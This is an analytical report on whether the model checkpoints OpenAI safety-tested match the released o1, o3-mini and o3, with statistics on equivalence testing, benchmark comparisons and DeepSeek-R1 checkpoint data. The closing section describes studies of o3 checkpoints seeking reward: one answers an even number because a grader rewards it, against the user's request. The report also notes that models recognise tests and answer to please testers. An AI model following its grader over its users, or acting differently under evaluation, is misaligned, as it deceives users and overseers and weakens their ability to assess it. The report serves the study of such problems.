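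For o3-mini, OpenAI ran more of its tests on the version it released. According to the system card of 31 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), it used a near-final checkpoint only for external red teaming and two persuasion tests, which relied on human participants. All the other evaluations used the final model. The red teaming included a jailbreaking contest run by Gray Swan, where the near-final checkpoint became available on 4 January, 27 days before the launch. Attacks on it succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 1.9% for o1 and 4.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI again described the later changes as small and incremental, and determined that risk recommendations based on the earlier tests remained valid.

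In both cards, OpenAI said the tested and released versions were nearly identical but did not publish the measurements readers would need to check this. It reported each group of tests for only one of the two checkpoints, so the published results include no direct comparison.

The o3 card has no "Scope of testing" section, and OpenAI does not call the changes between versions incremental in the card or state there that results from earlier checkpoints remain valid. OpenAI may have had less to explain because the final automated tests used launch candidates. But METR's evaluation used earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI offered less justification for these results than it had for o1 and o3-mini. Its reply to the Financial Times does not provide the missing justification, because OpenAI gave it before the release and was describing its general practice.

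OpenAI has continued to acknowledge that its published results and products can differ. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company openly acknowledged obtaining its scores under the best possible conditions, with slight differences from the models most people use in ChatGPT. That warning concerns performance figures in general, and a slight difference in a score may or may not mean a difference in risk.

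### Four meanings of "nearly identical"

Two versions of a model can be nearly identical in at least four ways. They can share a base model, have almost the same weights, get the same test scores within the margin of error, or pose the same level of risk. Each of these can be true while the next is false.

OpenAI mentioned a shared base model for both o1 and o3-mini, but this does not show that the versions' later training was similar. A company could train a base model for a few days to make a simple chatbot, and train the same base model with months of reinforcement learning to make a reasoning model. The two models' weights could differ considerably, and the reasoning model might solve many problems that the chatbot could not.

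**Almost the same weights.** One simple measure of how much training changed the weights is

relative change = ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ / ‖θ₁‖

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the earlier and later versions, and ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A short final round of training may produce a very small relative change and still have a large effect on scores. Suppose a checkpoint finds the right answer to 70 of 100 problems but writes 20 of those answers in a format that the automatic grader rejects, so it scores 50%. If a little more training fixes the formatting, the score rises to 70%, although the model is no better at solving the problems. Better formatting was one of the changes OpenAI described for o1.

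Two versions of a model can have the same score within error and still differ in risk, because a test usually covers only part of what could make a model dangerous. For example, both might correctly answer 59% of a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, while only the later one can guide a novice through weeks of experiments and adjust the plan when something goes wrong. If that guidance were good enough to reach the High threshold, the risk level would have changed without any change in the score.

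Two versions of a model can have the same risk level even when their scores are clearly different. If a developer would start to worry only when a model scored about 80% on some test, a rise from 20% to 35% would be a large improvement but still well below that level. This may be the best way to reconcile OpenAI's position on o1 with Roon's. The released o1 could have been clearly better than the checkpoint, and the original risk ratings could still have been correct.

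The finding that o3 was below High depends only on the risk level, so the tested and released versions don't need to have the same weights or even the same scores. In practice, though, a developer has to show that any change in the relevant abilities was too small to take the model over a threshold.

### What would establish equivalence

The most direct evidence would come from running the same tests on both versions under the same conditions. The developer would then need to report both the difference it observed and how large the true difference could plausibly be.

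Suppose that each version attempts 100 tasks once and succeeds on about 59% of them. Assume for now that the samples are independent, with a separate random set of tasks for each version. If p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks per version, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n) = √(2 × 0.59 × 0.41/100) ≈ 0.070

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 14 percentage points. Even if both versions scored 59%, the result would be compatible with the later version being anywhere from 14 points worse to 14 points better.

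Such a small test would usually miss a modest improvement. If the true success rate rose from 59% to 64%, the comparison would find a statistically significant difference only about 11% of the time. This probability is called the *power* of a test, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The number of tasks needed for each version is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

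The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With p₁ = 0.59 and p₂ = 0.64, the answer is about 1,500 tasks per version. That is far more than the 170 tasks in METR's paper on time horizons, or the roughly 100 hacking puzzles that OpenAI used for o1.

#### Testing both versions on the same tasks

A developer can reduce these numbers considerably by giving both versions the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both versions and others are too hard for both, so if each version gets a different set, one may get more easy tasks by chance and appear better than it is.

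The difference in scores then depends only on the tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. If b is the share of tasks that only the later version solves, and c is the share that only the earlier version solves, the difference is b − c, and its standard error is

SE = √([b + c − (b − c)²]/n)

Suppose, as an illustration, that the versions get the same result on 90 of 100 tasks and each solves five that the other does not, so b and c are both 0.05. The standard error is then about 0.032, and the 95% interval is about 6 points in each direction instead of 14. If the results were unrelated, two versions with a 59% success rate would disagree on about 48% of tasks. Two checkpoints from one training run should disagree much less often.

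Several attempts at each task can also help, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time, but they cannot make up for having too few tasks. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI acknowledges that its confidence intervals can underestimate uncertainty for this reason when a dataset is very small. The intervals can also be too narrow when a model has made only a few attempts and almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

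#### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A developer cannot conclude that two versions are equivalent just because it found no statistically significant difference between them. If the earlier version solved 59 of 100 tasks and the later one solved 69 of a separate 100, the difference would not be significant, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +23 percentage points. The versions might be equally capable, but the later one might also be much better. Treating such a result as proof of equivalence would also reward poor testing, because a developer that used fewer tasks would be less likely to find a significant difference.

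An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then assumes that the versions differ by at least that much unless the data show otherwise. In the usual method, *two one-sided tests*, a margin of 5 points means that the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference must fall between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because the method allows a 5% chance of error at each end.

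For a dangerous ability, a developer may only need to rule out an increase. It then needs only one of the two tests, which is whether the upper end of the interval is below +5. The table shows roughly how many tasks each approach would take.

| Aim | Separate tasks for each version | Same tasks for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a real change of 5 points | 1,500 per version | 310 |
| Show that the difference is less than 5 points in either direction | 1,700 per version | 340 |
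| Rule out an increase of 5 points or more | 1,200 per version | 250 |

(The figures assume one attempt per task, success rates near 59% and 80% power. The last column also assumes that the versions get different results on 10% of tasks. In the second and third rows, the versions are in fact equally good.)

A statistically significant difference doesn't rule out equivalence either. With 10,000 shared tasks and the same rate of disagreement, a 1-point improvement would be significant, but the confidence interval would run only from about 0.4 to 1.6 points. The later version would almost certainly be better, but by much less than a 5-point margin.

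The right margin depends on how close the model is to a threshold. An increase of 5 points may be harmless if the tested version was 30 points below the level of concern, but not if it was 3 points below. For o3, the margin would have to be narrowest in biology. Reducing the margin from 5 points to 2 would require about six times as many tasks to show equivalence.

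## How the successive models called o3 differed

OpenAI has not published a comparison of two versions of o3 on the same tasks under the same conditions. The closest substitutes are scores that OpenAI and outside organizations obtained at different times from different models named o3. They come from two public benchmarks and from the system card for deep research, a product that OpenAI built on an early version of o3. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of further training, but they show how much results can vary between models with the same name.

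### ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation tested both o3-preview and the released o3 on 100 puzzles that it keeps semi-private to catch models that do well only because they trained on the public ones.

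ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3-preview scored about 76% when it generated 6 samples (complete attempts) per puzzle, and about 88% with 1,024. The released o3 scored much lower, with 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (April 2025).

At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. The answers that came back first were more likely to be correct, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models also failed at lower settings. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published about six months after the o3-preview test, gives a high-effort score of 60.8%, so the 82% was far too high.

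| Model | Setting | Score on the 100 semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| o3-preview | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Released o3 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released o3 | Medium effort | 53%, with 7 unanswered puzzles counted as wrong |
| Released o3 | High effort, April 2025 | No official score |
| Released o3 | High effort, later test | 60.8% |

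ARC Prize labels both o3-preview's 76% and the released o3's 41% as "low", but the label refers to the smaller number of samples for o3-preview and to the lowest reasoning setting for the released o3. ARC Prize says that OpenAI had it set both the number of samples and the usual reasoning effort for o3-preview.

The high-effort score is probably the best one to compare with o3-preview's 75.7%, and the gap between them is 15 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

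#### Five differences between the models

ARC Prize lists five differences, based largely on what OpenAI told it:

- The released o3 is a different model from o3-preview.
- It can process images, while o3-preview handled only text.
- It does not offer as much computing time per question.
- OpenAI did not train it directly on ARC-AGI data, as it had o3-preview.
- OpenAI tuned it for chat and other products.

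The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model is smaller and has a different architecture. ARC Prize's article mentions that the released model uses less computing time, but not that it is smaller.

Computing time could explain much of the gap without any change in the weights. Suppose a model solves a certain puzzle on 30% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different. With one attempt, it has a 30% chance of success. With six attempts, it can submit the answer that appears most often, and it will be right whenever at least two attempts agree on the correct one. The probability of that is

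1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.58

The same weights would therefore succeed almost twice as often. OpenAI has not explained how o3-preview combined its samples, but ARC Prize thinks such systems use some form of voting.

The pre-release o3 used far more computation per puzzle than the released model. ARC Prize counted 33.5 million tokens for the 6-sample run, or about 335,000 per puzzle, and 5.7 billion for the 1,024-sample run, or 57 million per puzzle. The released o3 cost about $0.50 per puzzle at high effort, which would buy about 62,000 output tokens at $8 per million, the price OpenAI charged from June 2025.

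The training data may also have mattered. In its December article, ARC Prize says OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. (The April article says 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which is less precise.) This kind of training changes the weights but might make a model better at colored-grid puzzles without making it better at much else. ARC Prize noted in December that it had not yet tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

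To separate these causes, ARC Prize would need to run o3-preview with a single sample, run the released o3 with six samples and a vote, and test a version of o3-preview that had not seen the puzzles. The 15-point gap is between two complete systems, so without these tests it may be weak evidence of how much the later training strengthened or weakened the model itself.

### FrontierMath

A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3 on 20 December 2024, when other models scored only about 2%. Epoch AI tested the released model and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025, two days after the release (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

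OpenAI had partly qualified its claim from the start. In the December livestream, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 scored above 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to an article reproduced by BusinessGhana. OpenAI's published results also included a lower-bound score. The article therefore describes the higher figure as a likely upper bound, obtained by a version that used more computing power than the released o3, and does not accuse OpenAI of lying.

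Wenda Zhou of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had optimized the released model for speed and real-world use. Candid.Technology quotes Zhou as saying the changes made it "more cost efficient" and more useful in general. This explains why the models might differ, but not how much of the gap the changes caused.

The tests also differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the discrepancy. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed more computing time, or tested a different set of problems. The paper mentions two versions of the benchmark, one with 180 problems and one with 290. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test.

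The change of problems alone probably cannot explain the lower score. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 old problems and the model failed all 110 new ones, it would still score about 16%, well above 10%.

The scaffold and computing time could explain the rest. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar discrepancy for o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 32% of the problems at high effort with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own scaffold. That gap is wider than o3's, although both organizations tested a model called o3-mini. Different scaffolds, computing time and problems may therefore be enough to cut a score by more than half.

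OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Epoch AI. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI says that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. These ties are another reason to give more weight to results that Epoch AI obtained itself, though they don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

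### Deep research and the April system card

ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath measure general reasoning, and OpenAI did not use either as a Preparedness evaluation for o3. A comparison more relevant to safety is possible because in February 2025 OpenAI had released deep research, a tool that searches the web, reads many sources and writes a report.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that deep research runs on an early version of o3 optimized for web browsing. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach the model to search, click, scroll, read files and combine what it found. The model is therefore a specialized branch of o3, not necessarily a direct predecessor of the April release. Some differences between the two may come from this specialization, and others from the released model's additional training.

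OpenAI ran the Preparedness evaluations on the final launched version of deep research, which it calls "post-mitigation", and on a "pre-mitigation" research model that had different post-training and lacked the additional safety training. The pre-mitigation model served much the same purpose as o3's helpful-only model, although OpenAI may have trained the two differently.

The deep research scores in the table are for the launched model.

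| Test | Deep research, February 2025 | o3, April 2025 | Changes in the test or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag: high school, college, professional | 82%, 55%, 47% | 89%, 68%, 59% | Neither model could browse, and both had 12 attempts. OpenAI describes the harness and challenges in the same way but does not name the version of o3. |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 27% without browsing, 28% with | Between 42% and 54% for the helpful-only model with browsing; below 42% for all others | Same 108 questions. The best o3 score comes from a model without refusals. |
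| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 68% without browsing, 72% with | Roughly 63–73% without browsing, 70–80% with | OpenAI states no change in the questions. The o3 ranges are inferred from its comparisons with human experts. |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68% with or without browsing | 71% | Same 477 tasks and a similar internal scaffold. The o3 score is for the helpful-only model. |
| OpenAI pull requests | 30% above o1 | 44% | Neither model could browse. The o3 score is for the launch candidate. |

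#### Differences that hold up

One of the clearest improvements was on the hacking puzzles, where o3 in April scored 7 points higher at the high-school level, 13 at the college level and 12 at the professional level. OpenAI attributes o3's advantage over earlier o-series models to better use of tools and an ability to make use of long attempts. It does not give the number of puzzles at each level. If there were 35 professional puzzles, for example, 12 points would be only about four puzzles.

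Browsing would have reversed this result. With web access, deep research solved 92% of the high-school puzzles, 91% of the college ones and 70% of the professional ones, more at each level than o3 solved without browsing. But OpenAI found that the model had often come across published solutions. When OpenAI removed those attempts, deep research's success rate on a single try fell from 56.8% to 39% on the college puzzles and from 29.6% to 17.7% on the professional ones. These lower rates were within the margin of error of the results without browsing.

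The gap on ProtocolQA is also large. The median expert scored 42%, and the helpful-only model with browsing was the only o3 version to reach that score. No deep research version, including the pre-mitigation one, scored above 28%. The difference is at least 14 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points if the results were independent.

The helpful-only model had custom post-training, so better elicitation may have contributed to that gain. A reader who relied on the February results would still have underestimated what a version of o3 could do two months later in the category where OpenAI thought its models were closest to the High threshold.

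#### Differences that remain unclear

The results on the tacit knowledge questions may not have changed at all. OpenAI gives the exact o3 scores only in a chart, but its text is enough to estimate them. All the o3 models it plotted scored between 63% and 80%, and browsing added 7 points to the launch candidate's score. That candidate therefore scored between about 63% and 73% without browsing, and between 70% and 80% with it. Deep research's scores of 68% and 72% fall within these ranges.

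On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the helpful-only version of o3 and the launched version of deep research is only 3 points. Because the comparison is between these two versions, it provides little evidence about the effect of further training. The pull request test is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's text describes deep research's result only as "30%" better than o1's. If that means 30 percentage points, an o1 score of 14% would put deep research level with o3 at 44%.

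On OpenAI's coding interview questions, deep research scored 79%, below o3-mini, while the o3 launch candidate's score was close to perfect. But there are only 18 questions, all short and self-contained. A model trained to search the web might be worse at these without being much weaker at programming in general.

#### Changes in behavior

Some ordinary safety results also changed. BBQ is a test of social bias that includes ambiguous questions, to which the correct answer is that there is not enough information. Deep research, the earlier model, got 63% of these right, compared with 94% for o3, so it guessed much more often. On unambiguous questions, the two were almost equal, with 95% for deep research and 93% for o3.

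The difference was smaller on StrongReject, a test of common jailbreaks, where deep research gave safe responses 93% of the time and o3 97%. On PersonQA, which asks for facts about people, the hallucination rate was 13% for deep research and 33% for o3. Deep research relied heavily on web searches, so the higher rate does not mean that o3 had become less truthful.

#### Expert probing of the earlier model

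The April card's "on the cusp" warning about biology first appeared in the deep research card. OpenAI acknowledged this and repeated the passage almost word for word. Its overall judgment in biology stayed the same despite the higher ProtocolQA score.

Human experts also supported that judgment for deep research. Specialists from the company Signature Science explored whether the pre-mitigation model could help design new biological threats. They found it meaningfully better than o1 at connecting ideas from different sources. However, none of the 31 scenarios they analyzed reached a "high" or "critical" level, and the model produced no answer they considered both new and technically feasible. Other experts, who had limited access to the model, thought it would not fully enable an average novice to create a biological threat.

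OpenAI's April card reports no comparable assessment of o3's biological abilities. The expert red teaming it describes tested o3's safeguards. If the Safety Advisory Group considered the earlier expert findings when assessing o3, it was relying on results from a model that did worse than o3 on at least one biology test.

### Variants and changes after the release

After April 2025, OpenAI introduced Codex, a coding agent whose model, codex-1, is a version of o3 optimized for software engineering. It also replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, with one based on o3. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, lists an OpenAI document on the new Operator model as an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card. An addendum supplements the original card, so readers still depend on the April results for anything OpenAI did not retest.

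Deep research shows why a variant may need its own tests. A model that reads websites can encounter prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in the pages. OpenAI created a new test for this risk. Before safety training, text attacks succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time, depending on the type of attack, and attacks involving images succeeded between 5% and 19% of the time. In the launched model, most types never succeeded, and the highest rate was 2.6%. Test results for an ordinary chatbot would not have revealed the problem or the improvement.

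ARC Prize, an outside group, retested o3-pro, the version designed to think for longer, but measured its ability and not its safety. At high effort, o3-pro scored 59.3% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly below o3's 60.8%, and cost about eight times as much. More computing time therefore does not always improve a score, at least as o3-pro used it. The result does not rule out gains on dangerous tasks, which might benefit more from longer reasoning than the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles did.

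#### The retest after the price cut

On 10 June 2025, the day it released o3-pro, OpenAI cut the API price of o3 by 80%. The size of the cut raised the possibility that OpenAI had replaced the model with a cheaper one. OpenAI said it was serving exactly the same model more efficiently, and the software developer Simon Willison noted that an OpenAI employee had credited the engineers who optimized it.

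After OpenAI cut the price of the o3 API, ARC Prize reran its benchmark on o3-2025-04-16, the dated name for the released model, and "observed no difference in performance" from the original results, according to Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance*. Digitpatrox concludes from this that OpenAI did not swap the model.

The puzzle retest, OpenAI's statement and the unchanged dated model name are together good evidence that customers were using the same model as before. A retest on puzzles can reveal a large loss of ability, but it could miss a small one or a change in how the model responds to dangerous requests.

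An outsider could do this because the released o3 was publicly available and ARC Prize already had results for it. No one outside OpenAI can do the same for the April launch candidate unless the company provides access. After OpenAI removes o3 from its API, outsiders will need the company's help to test the released model too.

### Whether the earlier version was weaker

Some early checkpoints were weaker than the models OpenAI later released. The early version of o3 that powered deep research did worse than April's o3 on the hacking puzzles and ProtocolQA. An OpenAI employee also said that the released o1 was better than the checkpoint used in the Preparedness tests.

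o3-preview, the earliest of the models, did better than the released o3 on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI reported a higher FrontierMath score in December than Epoch AI measured after the release. Extra computing time and different test conditions may explain much of the difference. But OpenAI confirmed that it had changed the model, and optimizing a model for speed, cost and conversation could plausibly make it worse at some difficult problems.

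Tests of an early checkpoint may therefore understate or overstate what the released model can do, and the direction can differ from one ability to another. A finding that the checkpoint was not dangerous is more reassuring if the checkpoint was stronger than the released model, but may be falsely reassuring if it was weaker. The checkpoint's date is not enough to show which was stronger.

An apparent loss of ability may also be reversible. If o3-preview did better mainly because it made many attempts, a user of the released o3 could recover part of that advantage by running the model repeatedly and choosing the most common answer. If the advantage came from training on the puzzles, it would be harder to recover because the user would have to change the model.

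## How much capability and behavior change between checkpoints of one training run

The models compared so far differed in too many ways to show the effect of further training. Testing checkpoints saved during a single training run isolates that effect better. OpenAI has not published such a study of o3's dangerous abilities. But DeepSeek has published scores for successive versions of a similar reasoning model, and researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have compared checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning to see how its behavior changed.

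### What developers change late in training

Post-training usually takes place in rounds. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, names three main methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** The model learns to imitate example answers.
- **Preference training:** The model learns to give the kinds of answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate more highly.
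- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards:** The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check.

In each round of training, the developer has the current model generate answers, scores them and trains the model on the results. Two checkpoints saved a week apart may therefore differ by a little more of the same training or by a whole round with a new purpose. For o3, the later training could have included more reasoning problems, practice with tools or with following instructions, or examples of refusals. OpenAI may also have corrected faults that testers found.

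Correcting a model's behavior can have side effects. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the next model. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

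A later version is not always a continuation of an earlier one, either. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI ran each post-training stage of its Olmo 3 models several times with different settings. At an earlier stage, it trained two copies of the larger model in parallel and then merged them. In a process like this, the checkpoint that outside testers receive and the released model may have been trained separately from the same earlier checkpoint.

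### Ability, elicitation and tendency

Suppose a checkpoint solves 40% of a set of hacking puzzles and a later one solves 60%. The later model may have learned new techniques, which would be a change in ability. Or both models may know the same techniques but the later one applies them more reliably, in which case the ability is the same but easier to elicit. The earlier model may also have refused to attempt some of the puzzles, which would be a difference in tendency.

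A model's ability is what it can do under the best conditions anyone can arrange. OpenAI's warning about lower bounds implies that no test measures this directly. Guo and colleagues tested R1-Zero on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. With the same weights, the model got 77.9% of the answers right when they counted single attempts and 86.7% when they took the most common answer from 16 attempts.

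Before its reinforcement learning, the model had scored only 15.6% on single attempts. This sounds as if it could hardly do the problems at all, but a low score on single attempts is compatible with considerable hidden ability. If the model had a 15.6% chance on every problem, the probability of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.156)¹⁶ ≈ 0.93

The true figure must have been lower, because some problems were much harder than others and the model may never have solved the hardest ones. Still, some of the gain from 15.6% to 77.9% probably came from the model consistently solving problems it had previously solved only occasionally.

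The way reinforcement learning works makes this likely. DeepSeek's method, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question 16 times and gives each attempt *i* an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training then favors the attempts with a positive advantage. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing about how to answer the question correctly. The method therefore works on problems the model can already solve at least occasionally.

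*Select and Improve* (2026) supports this view. In its experiments, reinforcement learning taught models to match problems with strategies already in their pretraining data, and improving those strategies was sometimes less important. Guo and colleagues likewise think that DeepSeek's base model could already produce plausible solutions and that reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. But they also observed that R1-Zero wrote longer chains of thought as training went on and increasingly checked its own work, so it did not simply repeat what the base model would have done.

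If later training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, a developer running safety tests can anticipate much of the change by giving an early checkpoint many attempts, good tools and some fine-tuning. But no amount of effort on the early checkpoint will reveal new abilities that later training creates.

### DeepSeek-R1, version by version

Guo and colleagues report scores for R1-Zero, three development versions and the final R1. DeepSeek trained them as follows:

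- **R1-Zero:** reinforcement learning alone, starting from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base
- **Dev1:** a new start from the same base model, with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning
- **Dev2:** reinforcement learning focused on reasoning
- **Dev3:** more supervised fine-tuning, on both reasoning and other material such as writing
- **R1:** a second stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct answers

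| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
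| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers the model's answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Some scores rose while others fell. Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME and 30 points lower on the Chinese olympiad. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of reasoning performance to the small fine-tuning dataset. The AIME score recovered over the next two steps, but the final R1 was still 9 points below R1-Zero on the olympiad.

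Testing Dev1 to judge R1 would have underestimated R1 by 21 points on AIME and 47 on Aider-Polyglot. With Dev3, the errors would have been 2 and 9 points. But Dev3 would have been a poor guide to how much people would like R1's answers, because its AlpacaEval score was 25 points lower than R1's.

The full results include 20 measures on a percentage scale. The next table shows how far they moved at each step, in either direction.

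| Step | Main training | Median change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero to Dev1 | Supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning | 6.3 points | −30.1 (CNMO 2024) |
| Dev1 to Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 5.2 points | +18.9 (Aider-Polyglot) |
| Dev2 to Dev3 | Supervised fine-tuning on broader material | 2.0 points | +19.2 (Aider-Polyglot) |
| Dev3 to R1 | Reinforcement learning with broader rewards | 2.6 points | +25.5 (AlpacaEval 2.0) |

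In the last two steps, the typical score moved by only 2 or 3 points, but each step moved at least one score by about 20 points or more. A claim that two versions perform almost equally can therefore be true of most tests but badly wrong about one. If that test measures a dangerous ability, an average over all the tests will hide the change.

#### How quickly the scores moved

Over R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose unevenly, by an average of 0.6 points per 100 steps. The score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length of the model's answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. This shows how hard it can be to separate ability from elicitation, since a model that runs out of space may fail on a problem it could otherwise have solved.

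The second stage of reinforcement learning, which turned Dev3 into R1, lasted 1,700 steps. Over that stage, the AIME score rose by only 0.1 points per 100 steps, mainly because the model had already done so much reasoning training. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 steps, after finding that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them. If all the 25.5-point gain on AlpacaEval came from those 400 steps, that score rose by more than 6 points per 100 steps, over 60 times as fast as the AIME score.

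Ettinger and colleagues put the total training time of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 56 days, with 47 for pretraining and related stages and about 9 for post-training. The model improved at each of the three post-training stages. The team later extended the reinforcement learning, and the resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, performed better.

Nine days is less than the time METR had with o3, by either published figure. At that pace, a model could go through a whole new stage of training while outsiders were still evaluating the checkpoint they started with. OpenAI very likely spent longer post-training o3, given how much it had increased the computing power, so its checkpoints may have become outdated more slowly.

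#### Whether developers could predict the change

Changes within a single stage may be fairly predictable. Training adjusts a model's tables of weights, and each adjustment can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the strongest pattern accounted for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning across 8 models and 7 training algorithms, and that it grew at a roughly steady rate. A method called AlphaRL extended this trend from a short early period of training, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping over 96% of the reasoning performance.

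If this held for o3, OpenAI could have tested a few early checkpoints and estimated the final model's reasoning scores with some confidence. But the finding concerns reasoning, not refusals or deception. The forecast also depends on training continuing as before. DeepSeek added preference rewards for the last 400 steps, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from Dev3's early training.

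#### How far these results apply to o3

DeepSeek and the Allen Institute used different base models, data and algorithms from OpenAI. Most of the DeepSeek results also compare whole stages of training, while o3's "near-final" checkpoints may have differed from the launch candidate by much less than a stage. On the other hand, R1 could not use tools such as search engines, so its results don't cover tool use, one of the main things OpenAI trained o3 to do. The median changes of 2 to 6 points show what is possible in a reasoning model's post-training, but they are not an estimate for o3.

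### Four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) announced joint work with Apollo Research on scheming. The two organizations used checkpoints from the capabilities-focused part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They have since published two more detailed studies of the same run.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined four of these checkpoints, from early to late in the run, to see whether the model was becoming a *reward-seeker*. A reward-seeker does what it believes its grader will reward, even if its users or developers want something else. For example, one late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

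Reward-seeking is normally hard to detect because graders mostly reward what developers want, so a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave the same way. Prompting the model to choose between the grader and the user does not work well, because some models recognize the question as a test and give the answer they think the testers want.

#### Design of the experiment

Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's graders reward one Python coding habit, such as using double quotes, while its leadership prefers another, such as using single quotes. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then trained one copy of a checkpoint on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks.

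If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use more double quotes than the second. The researchers measured the difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often the copy uses double quotes when it believes the grader prefers them, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes leadership prefers them. A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference over leadership's. Using log-odds keeps a habit that is already very common or very rare from looking less sensitive than it is.

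The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model could not learn the behavior by imitation. The two parties also had to want conflicting things, because in early trials with only one party, some models treated one authority's wishes as shared by the others.

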